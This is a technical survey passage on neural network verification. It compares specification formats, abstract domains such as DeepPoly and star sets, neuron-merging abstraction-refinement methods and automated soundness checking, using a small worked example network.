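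The new format would remove the notational need for some of the composite networks. A user could state LinearizeNN's limits as assertions about both X and Y. For dist-shift, a query could declare the generative model and the classifier separately and require the generative model's output to equal the classifier's input. But the solver would have to detect that these equations join the two networks. If it bounded each network separately, it would lose the relationships between pixels that the generative model was included to preserve.

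The only arithmetic operations in version 2.0 are addition, subtraction and multiplication, so other calculations, such as the sines and cosines in ml4acopf, must still be built into the network as layers.

Version 2.0 was adopted quickly. In 2026, every benchmark in the competition's regular track came in both the old and new versions. Tools could handle most of the new files and used the old ones when a new file contained something they didn't support. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track exist only in version 2.0, including one for monotonicity and one for isomorphic networks, both based on ACAS Xu. PyRAT's developers extended it to handle multiple inputs and networks, using zonotopes to track the relationships between them.

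### The costs of building it in

The verifier also has to approximate the added layers. Using a few ReLUs to compute a minimum may reduce precision only slightly, but the physical constraints in ml4acopf add functions that some tools cannot process. Bright, for example, supports only ReLU activations and did not enter that benchmark.

Skip connections and multiple copies of a network also require a verifier that handles general computation graphs, while some older tools expect a simple sequence of layers. In one nn4sys application, the original system was a tree of networks in which the first network's prediction determined which one ran next. Verifiers could not handle this switch conveniently. The designers therefore trained a single larger network to replace the tree, but a proof about that network does not carry over to the original system.

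The translation must also be correct. DNNV's reduction has a problem with strict inequalities, because the ReLUs it adds cannot distinguish "less than 0" from "equal to 0". For example, a counterexample to "x3 ≥ 0 or x3 ≤ 0" would need both x3 < 0 and x3 > 0, which is impossible. If the reduction replaced these strict inequalities with x3 ≤ 0 and x3 ≥ 0, then x3 = 0 would look like a counterexample.

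Shriver and colleagues avoid this by replacing "less than b" with "at most b′", where b′ is the largest number below b that the computer can represent. They acknowledge that there is no largest real number below b. A verifier that works with real numbers could therefore miss a violation between b′ and b. The gap is tiny, but because of it their equivalence proof depends on how the computer stores numbers.

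The specification itself can also be wrong. Boetius and Leue's printed definition of monotonicity requires one input coordinate to be at least as large in the second run, but does not require the other coordinates to stay the same. If two inputs agree in the chosen coordinate and differ elsewhere, the definition applies to them in both orders, so their outputs must be equal. Only a network that ignores all the other coordinates would satisfy it. Using the same values for those coordinates in both copies of the network corrects this. Boetius and Leue's equivalence theorem does not rule out such mistakes, since it shows only that the composite network matches the specification as written.

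Finally, the proof applies only to the composite model. LSNC's quadrotor dynamics come from a small network trained to imitate the real equations, so a stability proof does not account for that network's errors. In dist-shift, a proof covers the distorted images the generative model can produce, which may not include every sheared digit. In cGAN, the verifier checks an estimated distance. If the estimating network makes the same mistake as the image generator, the property can hold even though the car in the picture is at the wrong distance.

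### One language with compilers

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that people should write a specification once, in a high-level language, and let compilers translate it for each tool, including those used for training. Engineers often train a network to satisfy a property and then verify it, but the two steps use separate descriptions of the property, and researchers have found that these differ even for simple robustness. If both descriptions came from the same specification, engineers would train and verify the network for the same property.

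They also argue that VNN-LIB 1.0 is too low-level for people to write or check. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics needs a couple of thousand lines in that format, because each pixel has its own bounds. The format also cannot refer to a dataset, although many specifications cover a small region around every image in one.

CAISAR and Vehicle are two existing languages that let users write specifications separately from the network. CAISAR can pass one specification to many verifiers, and it supports properties that involve several networks. Vehicle has a stricter type system, which can catch errors such as a wrong input size before verification starts. It can also connect a proved property to a larger proof about the system that uses the network. However, it works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

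Engineers usually state requirements in terms of the real problem, while the network works on a numerical encoding of it. For instance, a rule about distances in feet may have to be rewritten as a rule about scaled inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between these two descriptions the *embedding gap*.

Such a compiler could keep the readable specification separate from the network and still add the layers that make the bounds precise. For Query A, the user would write only that x11 must exceed x12, and the compiler would create x13. It would also handle the negation and the strict inequalities, so users would no longer have to get these details right themselves.

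The argument for this approach is mostly about good engineering. Cordeiro and colleagues document problems with current tools but do not measure how many errors a shared language would prevent. A compiler can also have bugs, and proving it correct requires an exact definition of the language it produces. VNN-LIB 2.0 provides one, which Roy and colleagues have formalised in the proof assistant Agda. Their definition leaves it to others to supply the meaning of the network file. These files use the ONNX format, which still has no formal semantics. A working group began writing a semantics for part of ONNX in 2024 but had not announced a release date when Roy and colleagues' paper appeared.

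## Why is an abstraction hard to separate from its verifier?

A compiler could let people write a specification without thinking about how a verifier will process it. A set abstraction is harder to separate from the verifier because its results depend on how the verifier uses it. With DeepPoly's linear bounds, a verifier can show that x7 in the example network is at most 3, but if it turns those bounds into numbers too early, it can only show that x7 is at most 4.

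A set abstraction consists of constraints that hold whenever the network runs on an allowed input. A verifier also needs a procedure that computes bounds from these constraints, compares the bounds with the query, and refines the abstraction if they are too loose. The constraints are hard to separate from the procedure because the same constraints can prove different properties under different procedures, and constraints that suit one procedure may be of little use to another.

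### The division of labour in program analysis

The term "abstract domain" comes from *abstract interpretation*, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out in papers from 1977 and 1979. The theory divides the work between a general engine and a domain, which supplies the shapes, a way to join two shapes into one that contains both, and a transformer for each kind of statement. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) summarises the engine's part as applying the transformers, joining the results and repeating until it reaches a *fixed point*, a state that another round would not change.

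Loops are the main difficulty. Consider this program:

```
i = 0
while i < 100:
    i = i + 1
```

With intervals, the engine first finds that i is 0 at the top of the loop, then 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and so on for about 100 rounds. It would never finish on a loop without a limit. Analysers therefore use a *widening* operator, which jumps ahead but loses precision. The method in *Validating Concurrent Correctness Witnesses with Ghosts by Thread-Modular Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2026), for example, relies on each domain to provide one. Here, widening could replace the growing upper limit with infinity. The engine would then stop after a few rounds, but it would establish only that i is at least 100 after the loop, although it is exactly 100.

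A developer can replace intervals with a domain that records only signs and keep the same engine. *MetaphIR* (2026), which analyses where small compiler optimisations apply, uses a similar design. Its single evaluator handles both concrete and abstract values, so proving the abstract evaluation sound only requires proving each transformer sound.

This division lets developers combine any sound domain with the same engine and get a sound analysis that terminates. Precision still depends on the engine, however. An engine that ran 100 rounds before widening would have found the exact value of i.

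Neural network verification makes less use of this engine. Singh and colleagues write their example network as a loop-free program of ten assignments, each to a different variable. The analysis therefore needs only one pass and no widening. A general engine could treat a ReLU as a branch, analyse both cases and join the results, which is roughly what AI2 did. DeepZ and DeepPoly instead use a special rule for ReLUs, which is more precise.

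DeepPoly fits the Cousots' theory of abstract interpretation, with an abstract transformer and a soundness proof for each operation. But its affine transformer includes back-substitution through all the earlier layers. Most of the algorithm is therefore part of the abstract domain, and replacing the domain would mean replacing most of the verifier.

### Evaluation

A verifier gets an upper bound of 4 for x7 if it adds the separate maxima of x5 and x6, and 3 if it first substitutes their linear bounds back to the inputs. The looser bound comes entirely from the procedure, since the shape that DeepPoly's bounds describe contains no point where x7 is above 3. Back-substitution always finds the exact bound for this kind of shape because each neuron has only one lower and one upper linear bound, and the sign of the neuron's coefficient determines which one matters.

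Stopping early can still be better if the verifier has extra information about a hidden neuron. Suppose it uses the lower bounds x5 ≥ x3 and x6 ≥ x4, and has also run interval arithmetic, which shows that x7 is never negative. The next ReLU is then active, so x9 = x7. Query A needs a positive lower limit for x13 = x9 + 1 = x7 + 1:

- Inserting the range of x7 at this point gives x13 ≥ 1, which proves the property.
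- Continuing to the inputs gives x13 ≥ x3 + x4 + 1 = 2·x1 + 1, which can be as low as −1.

The second calculation replaces x7 with its linear bounds and loses the fact that x7 is never negative.

How a verifier evaluates the abstraction also affects the constraints it creates later, because each layer's constraints depend on the ranges computed for earlier layers. For example, the chord for x10 is looser if the verifier starts from CROWN's range for x8 than if it starts from the exact range. A verifier therefore cannot write down the whole abstraction before choosing how to evaluate it.

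### The query

For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly can use a lower line with slope 0 or slope 1. The two areas are equal for x5 and x6, so the area rule gives no reason to prefer either slope. But for Query A, the choice decides whether the proof succeeds:

| Slope for x5 and x6 | Range of x7 | Lower bound for x9 | Lower limit of x13 | Query A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3 | x9 = x7 | 1 | proved |
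| 1 | −2 to 3 | x9 ≥ x7 | −1 | unknown |

With slope 1, the lower bound on x7 is x3 + x4 = 2·x1, which can be −2. The upper bound is 3, so the ReLU for x9 now appears unstable, and the area rule picks the line x9 ≥ x7. This gives x13 ≥ 2·x1 + 1, which is too weak to prove the property. The line x9 ≥ 0 would still have proved it, but the area rule does not use the query.

Slope 1 is better for other queries, such as whether x7 is always at least 2·x1. It gives a lower bound of 0 on x7 − 2·x1, which proves the property, while slope 0 gives a lower bound of only −2.

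No pair of slopes works for every property. If the slopes for x5 and x6 are α and β, the lower bound is

x7 ≥ α·x3 + β·x4 = (α + β)·x1 + (α − β)·x2.

Both slopes must be 0 for this to prove that x7 is never negative, and both must be 1 for it to prove that x7 is at least 2·x1. Alpha-CROWN optimises the slopes for each query instead of using the same ones for all queries.

Shmuel and Katz's method for relaxing a few neurons together can use one set of slopes to decide which neurons to relax jointly, another to compute the joint constraints, and a third to compute the final limits. The best slopes may depend on how the verifier will use them, even within a single query.

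### Refinement

Splitting a query helps only if the abstraction can represent the facts that follow from the split. Suppose a verifier splits on the first two ReLUs of the example network. When both are active, x3 ≥ 0, x4 ≥ 0 and x7 = x3 + x4 = 2·x1.

| Set abstraction | What it keeps from the splits | Range of x7 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | x3 and x4 are each between 0 and 2 | 0 to 4 |
| DeepPoly | x5 = x3 and x6 = x4 | −2 to 2 |
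| Star sets | both equations, plus x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≥ 0 | 0 to 2 |

The true range of x7 is 0 to 2. The verifier cannot prove Query B with boxes, even after splitting on every ReLU before x7, because a box does not record that x3 and x4 depend on the same inputs. Splitting the input region works better. If the verifier cuts the range of x2 into four equal strips, interval arithmetic gives x7 ≤ 2.5 in each strip. For example, in the strip where x2 is between 0 and 0.5, x3 is at most 1.5 and x4 is at most 1. A box can represent each strip exactly, so the split itself loses no precision.

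DeepPoly can represent the state of each ReLU, which is enough to prove Query B. But its usual pass still covers the whole input square, as in the beta-CROWN example, so the lower limit is −2. DeepPoly's format could hold one split constraint. Because a bound may include earlier neurons, x3 ≥ 0 can become x2 ≥ −x1, which would replace x2 ≥ −1. If another split required x1 + 2·x2 ≥ 0, x2 would need a second lower bound, and the format allows only one. Beta-CROWN avoids this limit by adding split constraints to the calculation with multipliers.

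A *star set* describes points as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. A zonotope is the special case where the only constraints keep each weight between −1 and 1. The verifier nnenum, an entrant in Ladner and colleagues' competition, uses star sets. For the example network, the values after the first affine layer are

(x3, x4) = a1·(1, 1) + a2·(1, −1), with a1 and a2 between −1 and 1.

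If the first ReLU is active, the verifier adds the constraint a1 + a2 ≥ 0. If it is inactive, the verifier adds a1 + a2 ≤ 0 and sets the first coordinate of both vectors to 0. When both ReLUs are active, x7 = 2·a1 and the constraints require a1 ≥ |a2|, which gives the exact range of 0 to 2. Star sets can therefore represent any sequence of ReLU splits exactly, but finding a neuron's bounds generally requires linear programming, and exact analysis may produce a new star for every combination of ReLU states.

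Other abstractions allow other kinds of split. The verifier in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) represents differences between neurons as separate variables. When its bounds are too loose, it splits on whether a difference is positive or negative, whereas most verifiers would split on the state of one ReLU.

The monotonicity example from the previous section shows why differences are useful. Two copies of the network receive the same x2, and the second receives the larger first input, x1′. Separate ranges for the copies gave x7′ − x7 ≥ −3. But x3′ − x3 and x4′ − x4 both equal x1′ − x1, which is never negative. A ReLU preserves order, so x5′ − x5, x6′ − x6 and therefore x7′ − x7 are never negative either. An abstraction that tracks these differences proves the property without any splits.

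*Closing the Loop* (2026) concerns neural networks that control a system over many time steps. Its method can split the set of possible states at any step, while ordinary input splitting divides only the set at step 0. The method chooses between splitting a state set and splitting on a neuron by using the gradient of the final bound to estimate how much each would help. A verifier can split intermediate states this way only once it has an enclosure for them.

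### Cost

DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound per neuron because back-substitution would otherwise have to combine the bounds in exponentially many ways. A linear programming solver does not need to form these combinations, so keeping both lower bounds for 100 unstable ReLUs adds only 100 inequalities to the problem. The single bound therefore suits DeepPoly's procedure but is a poor choice for a linear programming solver, which could use the whole triangle formed by both lower bounds and the upper bound.

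The shape of the input region involves a similar trade-off. The largest value of a linear function over a box is a short sum, which a GPU can compute for many boxes at once. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) lets the verifier cut the input space along any hyperplane, where earlier methods cut along one input at a time. In the example network, the line x1 + x2 = 0 would separate the inputs that make the first ReLU active from those that make it inactive. But each half of the square is then a triangle, and the short sum no longer gives the exact maximum over it.

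*Fit-LRP* (2026) fits linear bounds to regions with flat sides, such as these triangles. In tests on safety properties of physical systems, it needed far fewer cases, and on some hard queries it was faster than leading GPU verifiers. However, it solves linear programs on the CPU and cannot yet use a GPU. Combining its tighter bounds with fast parallel bounding remains an open problem.

Boxes have an advantage when a verifier reuses earlier work. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) describes *proof templates*, which are shapes at a hidden layer that the verifier has already proved safe. For a new query, the verifier computes a shape at the same layer and checks whether it lies inside the template. If it does, the verifier doesn't need to analyze the rest of the network.

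For Query B, a box that limits x5 and x6 to between 0 and 1.25 is a valid template because their sum is at most 2.5. If a later query restricts both inputs to between −0.6 and 0.6, x5 and x6 are at most 1.2, and four comparisons complete the proof. Checking whether one general polyhedron contains another can require a linear program for each face, which is a good reason to use boxes for templates even though they bound x7 poorly. For the whole input square, x5 and x6 can each reach 2, so this template does not apply, although the property still holds.

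### Reluplex's relaxed problem

Reluplex changes its abstraction as it runs, so it has no fixed one that another verifier could simply take over. Katz and colleagues call the state of the search a *configuration*, which contains the tableau, the set of basic variables, the lower and upper bounds, the current values and the list of ReLU pairs. If we ignore the ReLU pairs, the tableau's equations and the bounds form a relaxed problem that every remaining counterexample must satisfy. Reluplex tightens this problem during the search by deriving new bounds and splitting on ReLUs.

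At the start of Query B, the relaxed problem is very weak. It requires x5 and x6 to be at least 0, but no equation connects them to x3 and x4. Without the ReLU pairs, x7 has no upper limit, which is worse than the bound from interval arithmetic. The relaxed problem becomes useful only as the search adds information to it.

Some of that information comes from the query. Reluplex derived x5 ≥ 0.5 from the requirement that a counterexample have x7 ≥ 2.5. This bound holds for every counterexample to Query B but not for the network in general, since x5 is 0 when both inputs are 0. A verifier that reused it for Query A could wrongly discard real inputs.

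The relaxed problem also depends on the pivots that the search has made. When the first two ReLUs are active, the tableau may contain either of these rows:

- x7 = x3 + x4, which gives an upper limit of 4, since x3 and x4 are at most 2
- x7 = 2·x1, which gives an upper limit of 2.

A sequence of pivots turns one form into the other without changing the solutions. But Reluplex derives bounds from individual rows, so in this case it can prove Query B immediately from the second row but would have to continue the simplex search with the first.

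Katz and colleagues did make Reluplex modular in another way, by presenting it as a theory solver that can work inside DPLL(T), the architecture that later inspired NeuralSAT. The SAT solver and Reluplex then exchange only choices of ReLU states and contradictions, so the SAT solver doesn't need access to the tableau. Contradictions are easier to reuse than the relaxed problem because they are logical consequences of the query. Elsaleh and colleagues rely on this when they save contradictions for later, stricter queries on the same network.

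### Soundness does not require a matched pair

A proof remains valid even if the abstraction and the procedure come from different developers. It requires only that every real run of the network satisfies the abstraction's constraints and that the procedure reports no limits tighter than those constraints allow. Developers can check these two conditions separately.

Shmuel and Katz's method, for example, lets users supply any technique for bounding single neurons, provided that its constraints follow from the query. The joint constraints must follow from those constraints, and the final limits must follow from all the constraints together. Shmuel and Katz prove that the final limits are then sound and at least as tight as those from the user's technique.

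DeepPoly records a negative lower limit for some ReLU outputs, a stricter rule than is needed to avoid false proofs about the network. Recording 0 instead would break the soundness proofs of DeepPoly's transformers, but the limit would still hold in every real run. A developer who combines DeepPoly with other bounding methods can therefore use the tighter limit, but has to justify it with an argument about real runs.

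The precision of a bounding pass can depend on the slope it uses for a ReLU. When the first ReLU of the example network is inactive, the ReLU for x8 must be inactive too. Davis and Wu look for such implications with quick bounding passes. With slope 0 for x6, the pass derives x8 = −x6 ≤ 0, which establishes the implication. With slope 1, it derives only x8 ≤ −x4, which can be as high as 2, so it misses the implication. The implication is true in both cases, and once one verifier has found it, any other verifier can use it for the same query or a stricter one.

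Every sound and complete verifier would give the same answers if it had unlimited time and exact arithmetic, whichever abstraction it used. The coupling between abstraction and verifier therefore affects what incomplete verifiers can prove and how long complete ones take.

### Is the coupling just an engineering habit?

Researchers usually design an abstraction and its algorithm together and publish them as one tool, so the coupling could just reflect how they organise their code. Some recent systems separate the parts. Ladner and colleagues describe ACT, an open-source framework in their competition, as generating constraints separately from solving them. ConstraintFlow is a language for writing abstract interpreters for neural networks, and the tool Neuton translates ConstraintFlow specifications into programs that can run on GPUs.

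In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) use these tools to test how much of the computation is due to the implementation. Their system, Scepter, separates calculations that depend only on the network's architecture from those that depend on its weights and inputs.

For example, in a small convolutional network where each neuron takes three neighbouring values as input, back-substitution starts with three coefficients for each output. Whatever the weights are, there are still three after the ReLU layer and five after the next convolution. A general implementation works out this pattern again in every analysis, and the GPU often has to wait while the CPU does so. Scepter works it out once for each architecture, then generates a program that can be reused with other weights and input regions.

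With exact arithmetic, the generated program gives the same bounds as the original analysis, so any improvement comes from running the analysis more efficiently. On GPUs, Scepter was on average 12 to 44 times faster than Neuton, depending on which of eight abstract interpreters it ran. It completed DeepPoly on a network with 13.6 million neurons, while the largest network any competing DeepPoly implementation completed had about 968,000.

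The extra speed also led to more proofs. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same input-splitting procedure with two implementations of DeepPoly: Scepter and auto_LiRPA, the library behind alpha-beta-CROWN. With a 25-second limit per query, Scepter proved 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA timed out. An apparent limit of DeepPoly can therefore be largely a limit of its implementation.

A ConstraintFlow specification describes the shapes, the transformers, and how to apply the transformers across the network, so the evaluation procedure is still part of the design. Scepter separates the algorithm from the way a computer runs it, which is easier than separating the abstraction from the algorithm.

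The small examples also suggest that the coupling is more than habit, because they do not depend on any software. However the code is organised, one pair of lower lines cannot prove both that x7 is never negative and that it is at least 2·x1. A verifier could avoid the choice by keeping both lines for each ReLU and using linear programming, or it could use star sets to represent every split exactly. But linear programs are slow to solve. In Wang and colleagues' tests, beta-CROWN handled cases thousands of times faster than a verifier that used them. Hardware accounts for some of that difference, and better solvers could reduce it. Until they do, a verifier that has to bound millions of cases needs an abstraction that its own algorithm can evaluate quickly.

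## What happens when the two are separated?

A smaller network is the easiest abstraction to use with another verifier, because most tools that can read the original network can also read the smaller one. One program can then build the abstraction and another can verify it. Set abstractions are harder to separate from the verifier, but some recent systems let developers write and check the parts of these abstractions separately.

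### Merging neurons

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) treats the verifier as a black box. The program sends queries to Marabou and reads the answers, without using Marabou's bounds or its search. The network must have a single output y, and the property must have the form y ≤ c for some number c. The smaller network's output must then be at least as high as y for every input.

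The method has five steps:

1. Split each hidden neuron into up to four copies. All of a copy's outgoing weights have the same sign, and raising its value always moves the output in the same direction. Together, the copies do exactly what the original neuron did.
2. Merge copies of the same type within a layer. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. Each incoming weight is the largest of the old ones if raising the neuron raises the output, and the smallest if raising it lowers the output.
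3. Verify the small network. If the property holds there, it also holds for the original.
4. If the verifier returns a counterexample, run the original network on it. If the original breaks the property too, answer "violated".
5. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Undo part of a merge and go back to step 3.

This loop, called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR), comes from the verification of conventional hardware and software. With a complete verifier, it always ends with the right answer because there are only finitely many merges to undo.

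When a query limits x11 from above in the example network, the method needs two copies of x6 because x6 raises x11 through x7 but lowers it through x8. One copy feeds x7 and the other feeds x8. The method can merge the first copy with x5, which only raises x11, but not the second.

### Query B after one merge

For Query B the output is x7 = x5 + x6, so raising either neuron raises the output and the method can merge them. Merging takes the larger of two weights, which is safe only if the value that weight multiplies is never negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, but the inputs x1 and x2 can be, so we first replace them with u1 = x1 + 1 and u2 = x2 + 1, which lie between 0 and 2. We adjust the biases to compensate and give the merged neuron the larger one.

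| Neuron | Weight on u1 | Weight on u2 | Bias | Weight towards x7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| x6 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The small network computes 2·ReLU(u1 + u2). Its maximum is 8, at x1 = x2 = 1, where the true value of x7 is 2. This bound is worse than the 4 from interval arithmetic, even though a complete verifier would analyse the small network exactly. The counterexample is spurious, and with only two neurons to separate, refinement restores the original network, so the merge has only added a round of verification.

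Without the shift, the result would have been unsound. The merged network would compute 2·ReLU(x1 + x2), which is 0 at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, although x7 is 2 there.

The single neuron ReLU(x1 + 1) was used earlier to prove Query B, but it bounds x7 only because x2 stays between −1 and 1. The merging rule uses only weights and biases. Its result is valid for all non-negative inputs, so the same small network can be used for many input regions, but the bound can be very loose for any particular region.

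The abstraction still depends on the query. To prove that x7 is always at least 0, the small network's output must be no higher than x7, so the method takes minima instead. The resulting output, 2·ReLU(u1 − u2 − 2), is 0 for every allowed input, which proves the property. The network built for Query B can't be used to prove this, because an output above x7 puts no lower limit on x7.

### Results on the aircraft networks

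Elboher and colleagues compared Marabou with and without abstraction on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 310 neurons including inputs and outputs. The first test used two properties on each of the 45 networks. The second used 900 robustness queries to check whether changing each input by up to 0.1 could make the second-best advice overtake the best. Each query had a 20-hour limit.

| | Two properties (90 queries) | Robustness (900 queries) |
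|---|---|---|
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time with abstraction | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average neurons in the final network | 385 | 104.4 |

The medians cover only queries that both versions solved, and the network sizes cover only queries that the abstraction solved. On the robustness queries, abstraction was usually far faster but solved 88 fewer. In the first test, the final networks were larger on average than the originals, because splitting neurons into copies can raise the number of neurons to about 1,200 before any merging. These networks were still easier to verify, presumably because many neurons stayed merged.

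The program started by merging as much as possible, which leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer. A more cautious start, which stopped merging once the small network violated the property on a sample input, was almost always slower on the aircraft networks, though Elboher and colleagues had expected it to work better. It was probably slower because Marabou checks very small networks so quickly that a few extra rounds add little time.

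After a spurious counterexample, the program chooses which neuron to separate by comparing each original neuron with the merged one. It multiplies the change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value, and separates the neuron with the largest product. In Query B, merging changed x6's weight on u2 from −1 to 1 and x6's value from 0 to 4, so the product is 2 × 4 = 8. The weights of x5 did not change, so its product is 0 and the program separates x6.

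Repeated refinement can take longer than verifying the original network directly, because a black-box verifier starts over in every round. A later method, residual reasoning, reuses information between rounds, but this makes abstraction partly dependent on the verifier again, since the verifier must split queries into cases.

The restriction to one output may be another drawback. Elboher and colleagues add a few neurons to combine several outputs into one and describe the increase as typically negligible. In *DeepAbstract* (2020), Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues object that the method grows exponentially with the number of outputs.

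### Using ranges as well as weights

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, make the small network more accurate by also using the range of each neuron. They need at most two copies of each neuron, one that raises the output and one that lowers it. Besides merging neurons, their tool NARv can "freeze" a neuron, which replaces it with a fixed limit. In Query B, freezing x6 at its upper limit of 2 leaves x5 + 2, which has a maximum of 4, still too high but half the bound from merging.

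At each step, NARv applies the operation that loses the least accuracy. Undoing these operations in an arbitrary order could produce a network that no longer bounds the original, so NARv keeps a graph of their dependencies.

NARv reduced verification time by up to 86.3% with the verifier Marabou and up to 78.0% with Planet. It was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the method of Elboher and colleagues. These tests are good evidence that the verifier is interchangeable. But the ranges depend on the input region, so a small network built for one region may not be valid for a larger region.

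### Adjusting the property

In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) try to avoid spurious counterexamples by changing the property along with the network. Merging neurons raises the network's output, so it can be safe to raise the property's limit too.

In one example, the original network's output lies between 680 and 714, and the property to prove is that it never exceeds 800. The merged network's output lies between 1,400 and 1,470, so all its values appear to violate the property. But the merged network's output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original's, so the limit for the merged network can be raised from 800 to 1,486. Its output stays below that limit, which proves the property for the original network.

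The weakness is that calculating the new limit requires an upper bound on the original network. Here that bound is 714, which already proves that the output never exceeds 800. The same thing happens whenever a raised limit leads to a proof. Let u be the upper bound on the original output, and l′ the lower bound on the merged network's output. The rule raises the limit from c to c + l′ − u. If the merged network never exceeds this, then in particular

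l′ ≤ c + l′ − u, and therefore u ≤ c.

But u ≤ c already proves the original property without a merged network. In Query B the rule cannot raise the limit, because the merged output can be as low as 0, while even DeepPoly's upper bound on x7 is 3.

Cohen and colleagues report a large improvement over the earlier CEGAR method. With a limit of two hours per ACAS Xu query and three days per MNIST query, their version finished 2,674 queries and the earlier one 1,618. They credit the adjusted property. The results on the aircraft networks suggest that much of the gain came from the bounds:

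| Version | Bounding method | ACAS Xu queries finished |
|---|---|---|
| Property unchanged | – | 397 |
| Property adjusted | Interval arithmetic | 397 |
| Property adjusted | DeepPoly | 833 |
| Property adjusted | Symbolic bound tightening | 851 |

Symbolic bound tightening is faster than DeepPoly but less precise. With interval arithmetic, adjusting the property did not increase the number of finished queries. On one of the three MNIST networks, the new version finished fewer queries than the old one (529 versus 595).

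Cohen and colleagues say that their approach is not coupled to any particular verifier. Any sound and complete verifier could indeed replace Marabou in the last step, but performance still depends heavily on which bounding method prepares the query.

### Clustering neurons in DeepAbstract

DeepAbstract merges neurons that behave alike on sample inputs. Ashok and colleagues record each neuron's values, group similar neurons with a standard clustering algorithm and keep one representative per group, which takes over the outgoing weights of the others. The method handles hundreds of inputs and several outputs, and it shrinks wide networks more. One MNIST network with six layers of 1,000 neurons shrank by 61.7% and lost 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

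The small network only imitates the original, so its output may be higher or lower than the original's, and a proof about it does not automatically hold for the original. One solution is to deploy the small network instead, so that DeepPoly only has to verify the network that will be used. DeepPoly finished in under 21 minutes on the network with a 61.7% reduction, but timed out after an hour on the original.

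The other solution is to transfer the proof. Ashok and colleagues run DeepPoly on the small network and then widen its bounds, layer by layer, to allow for the distance between each neuron and its representative. They acknowledge that the transfer generally depends on the verification algorithm and work it out only for DeepPoly.

They tested this on 200 images and a network with six layers of 300 neurons:

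| Reduction in network size | Images with a transferred proof | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None (DeepPoly on the original) | 197 | 48 min |
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 min |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 min |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

At a reduction of 19.4%, DeepPoly still proved the small network robust for 196 images, but none of the proofs transferred. The useful range is narrow, since some proofs still transferred at a reduction of 14.7%. The larger reduction saved two more minutes.

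Another problem is that the published definition measures distance only on the sample inputs, and neurons that agree on all the samples can differ elsewhere. If every sample had x2 = 0, x5 and x6 would be equal on all of them. Merging them would make x8 = x5 − x6 equal to 0 everywhere, and the measured distance would add no allowance for error, even though x8 ranges from −2 to 2 in the original network. A sound transfer needs a limit on the distance over the whole input region, so the counts in the table are guaranteed proofs only where the measured distances hold throughout that region.

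### Writing a set abstraction in parts

Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024), in *ConstraintFlow*, separate the mathematics of a set abstraction from the code that runs it. Their description of DeepPoly takes 13 lines, while an existing implementation has thousands. It has four parts:

| Part | What it contains for DeepPoly |
|---|---|
| Shape | Two numbers and two linear expressions for each neuron, and the condition that they bound its value |
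| Transformers | A rule for each operation, such as an affine step or a ReLU |
| Traversal | Which neurons back-substitution replaces next, what replaces them and when it stops |
| Flow | The order in which the analysis visits the neurons |

With this division, a developer can make back-substitution stop after two layers, or change the order of replacement, by editing one function. Working through the network layer by layer can be more precise than following one path at a time, but following paths allows more parallel computation.

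Each choice gives sound bounds, so the developer does not need a new soundness proof for every order or stopping point. Precision still depends on the combination, as it did for Query A in the previous section.

### Checking soundness automatically

Developers usually prove a new transformer sound by hand. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) formally defined ConstraintFlow and built a checker called ProveSound. For each transformer, ProveSound assumes that the bounds on the operation's inputs are correct, then uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether the true output could fall outside the new bounds. For an unstable ReLU, Z3 searches for a z between l and u at which max(0, z) is above the chord. None exists, so the upper bound is sound.

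A transformer has to work in any network, and Z3 can't check them all one by one, so ProveSound creates a *symbolic network* that contains only the neurons the transformer uses. Their values, bounds and weights are unknowns, and the check doesn't depend on any assumptions about the rest of the network. If the transformer also uses earlier neurons, as it does when it replaces a neuron with its linear bound, ProveSound adds those too. A successful check covers networks with any number of layers, but for operations such as affine steps it covers only layers up to a chosen width.

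Because the number of back-substitution steps depends on the network, the developer has to supply an *invariant*, a condition that should hold throughout. For an upper limit on x7, the invariant is that the current expression is never below x7. This is true of x5 + x6, of 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 and of x1 + 2. ProveSound checks that the invariant holds at the start and that one more substitution can't break it. If the invariant is too weak, the check can fail even though the transformer is sound.

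ProveSound verified specifications of seven existing methods, including interval arithmetic, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN. It also verified new transformers for five activation functions and a version of DeepPoly in which the lower line for an unstable ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1. That last check covers every slope alpha-CROWN might use for a ReLU, so no slope needs its own soundness proof.

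To test whether the checker finds mistakes, the researchers planted random errors in correct specifications. In the 2024 tests, these included changing a plus to a minus, a maximum to a minimum, a lower limit to an upper limit, or one function call to another with the same kinds of inputs. The 2024 checker caught an error in every operation tested. One such error would make DeepPoly substitute the upper bound of x6, instead of its lower bound, when computing an upper limit for x8 = x5 − x6. The result would be x8 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, although x8 can reach 2.

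The table gives ProveSound's times in seconds for two of the harder operations, affine steps with up to 2,048 neurons per layer and max pooling with up to 10 inputs.

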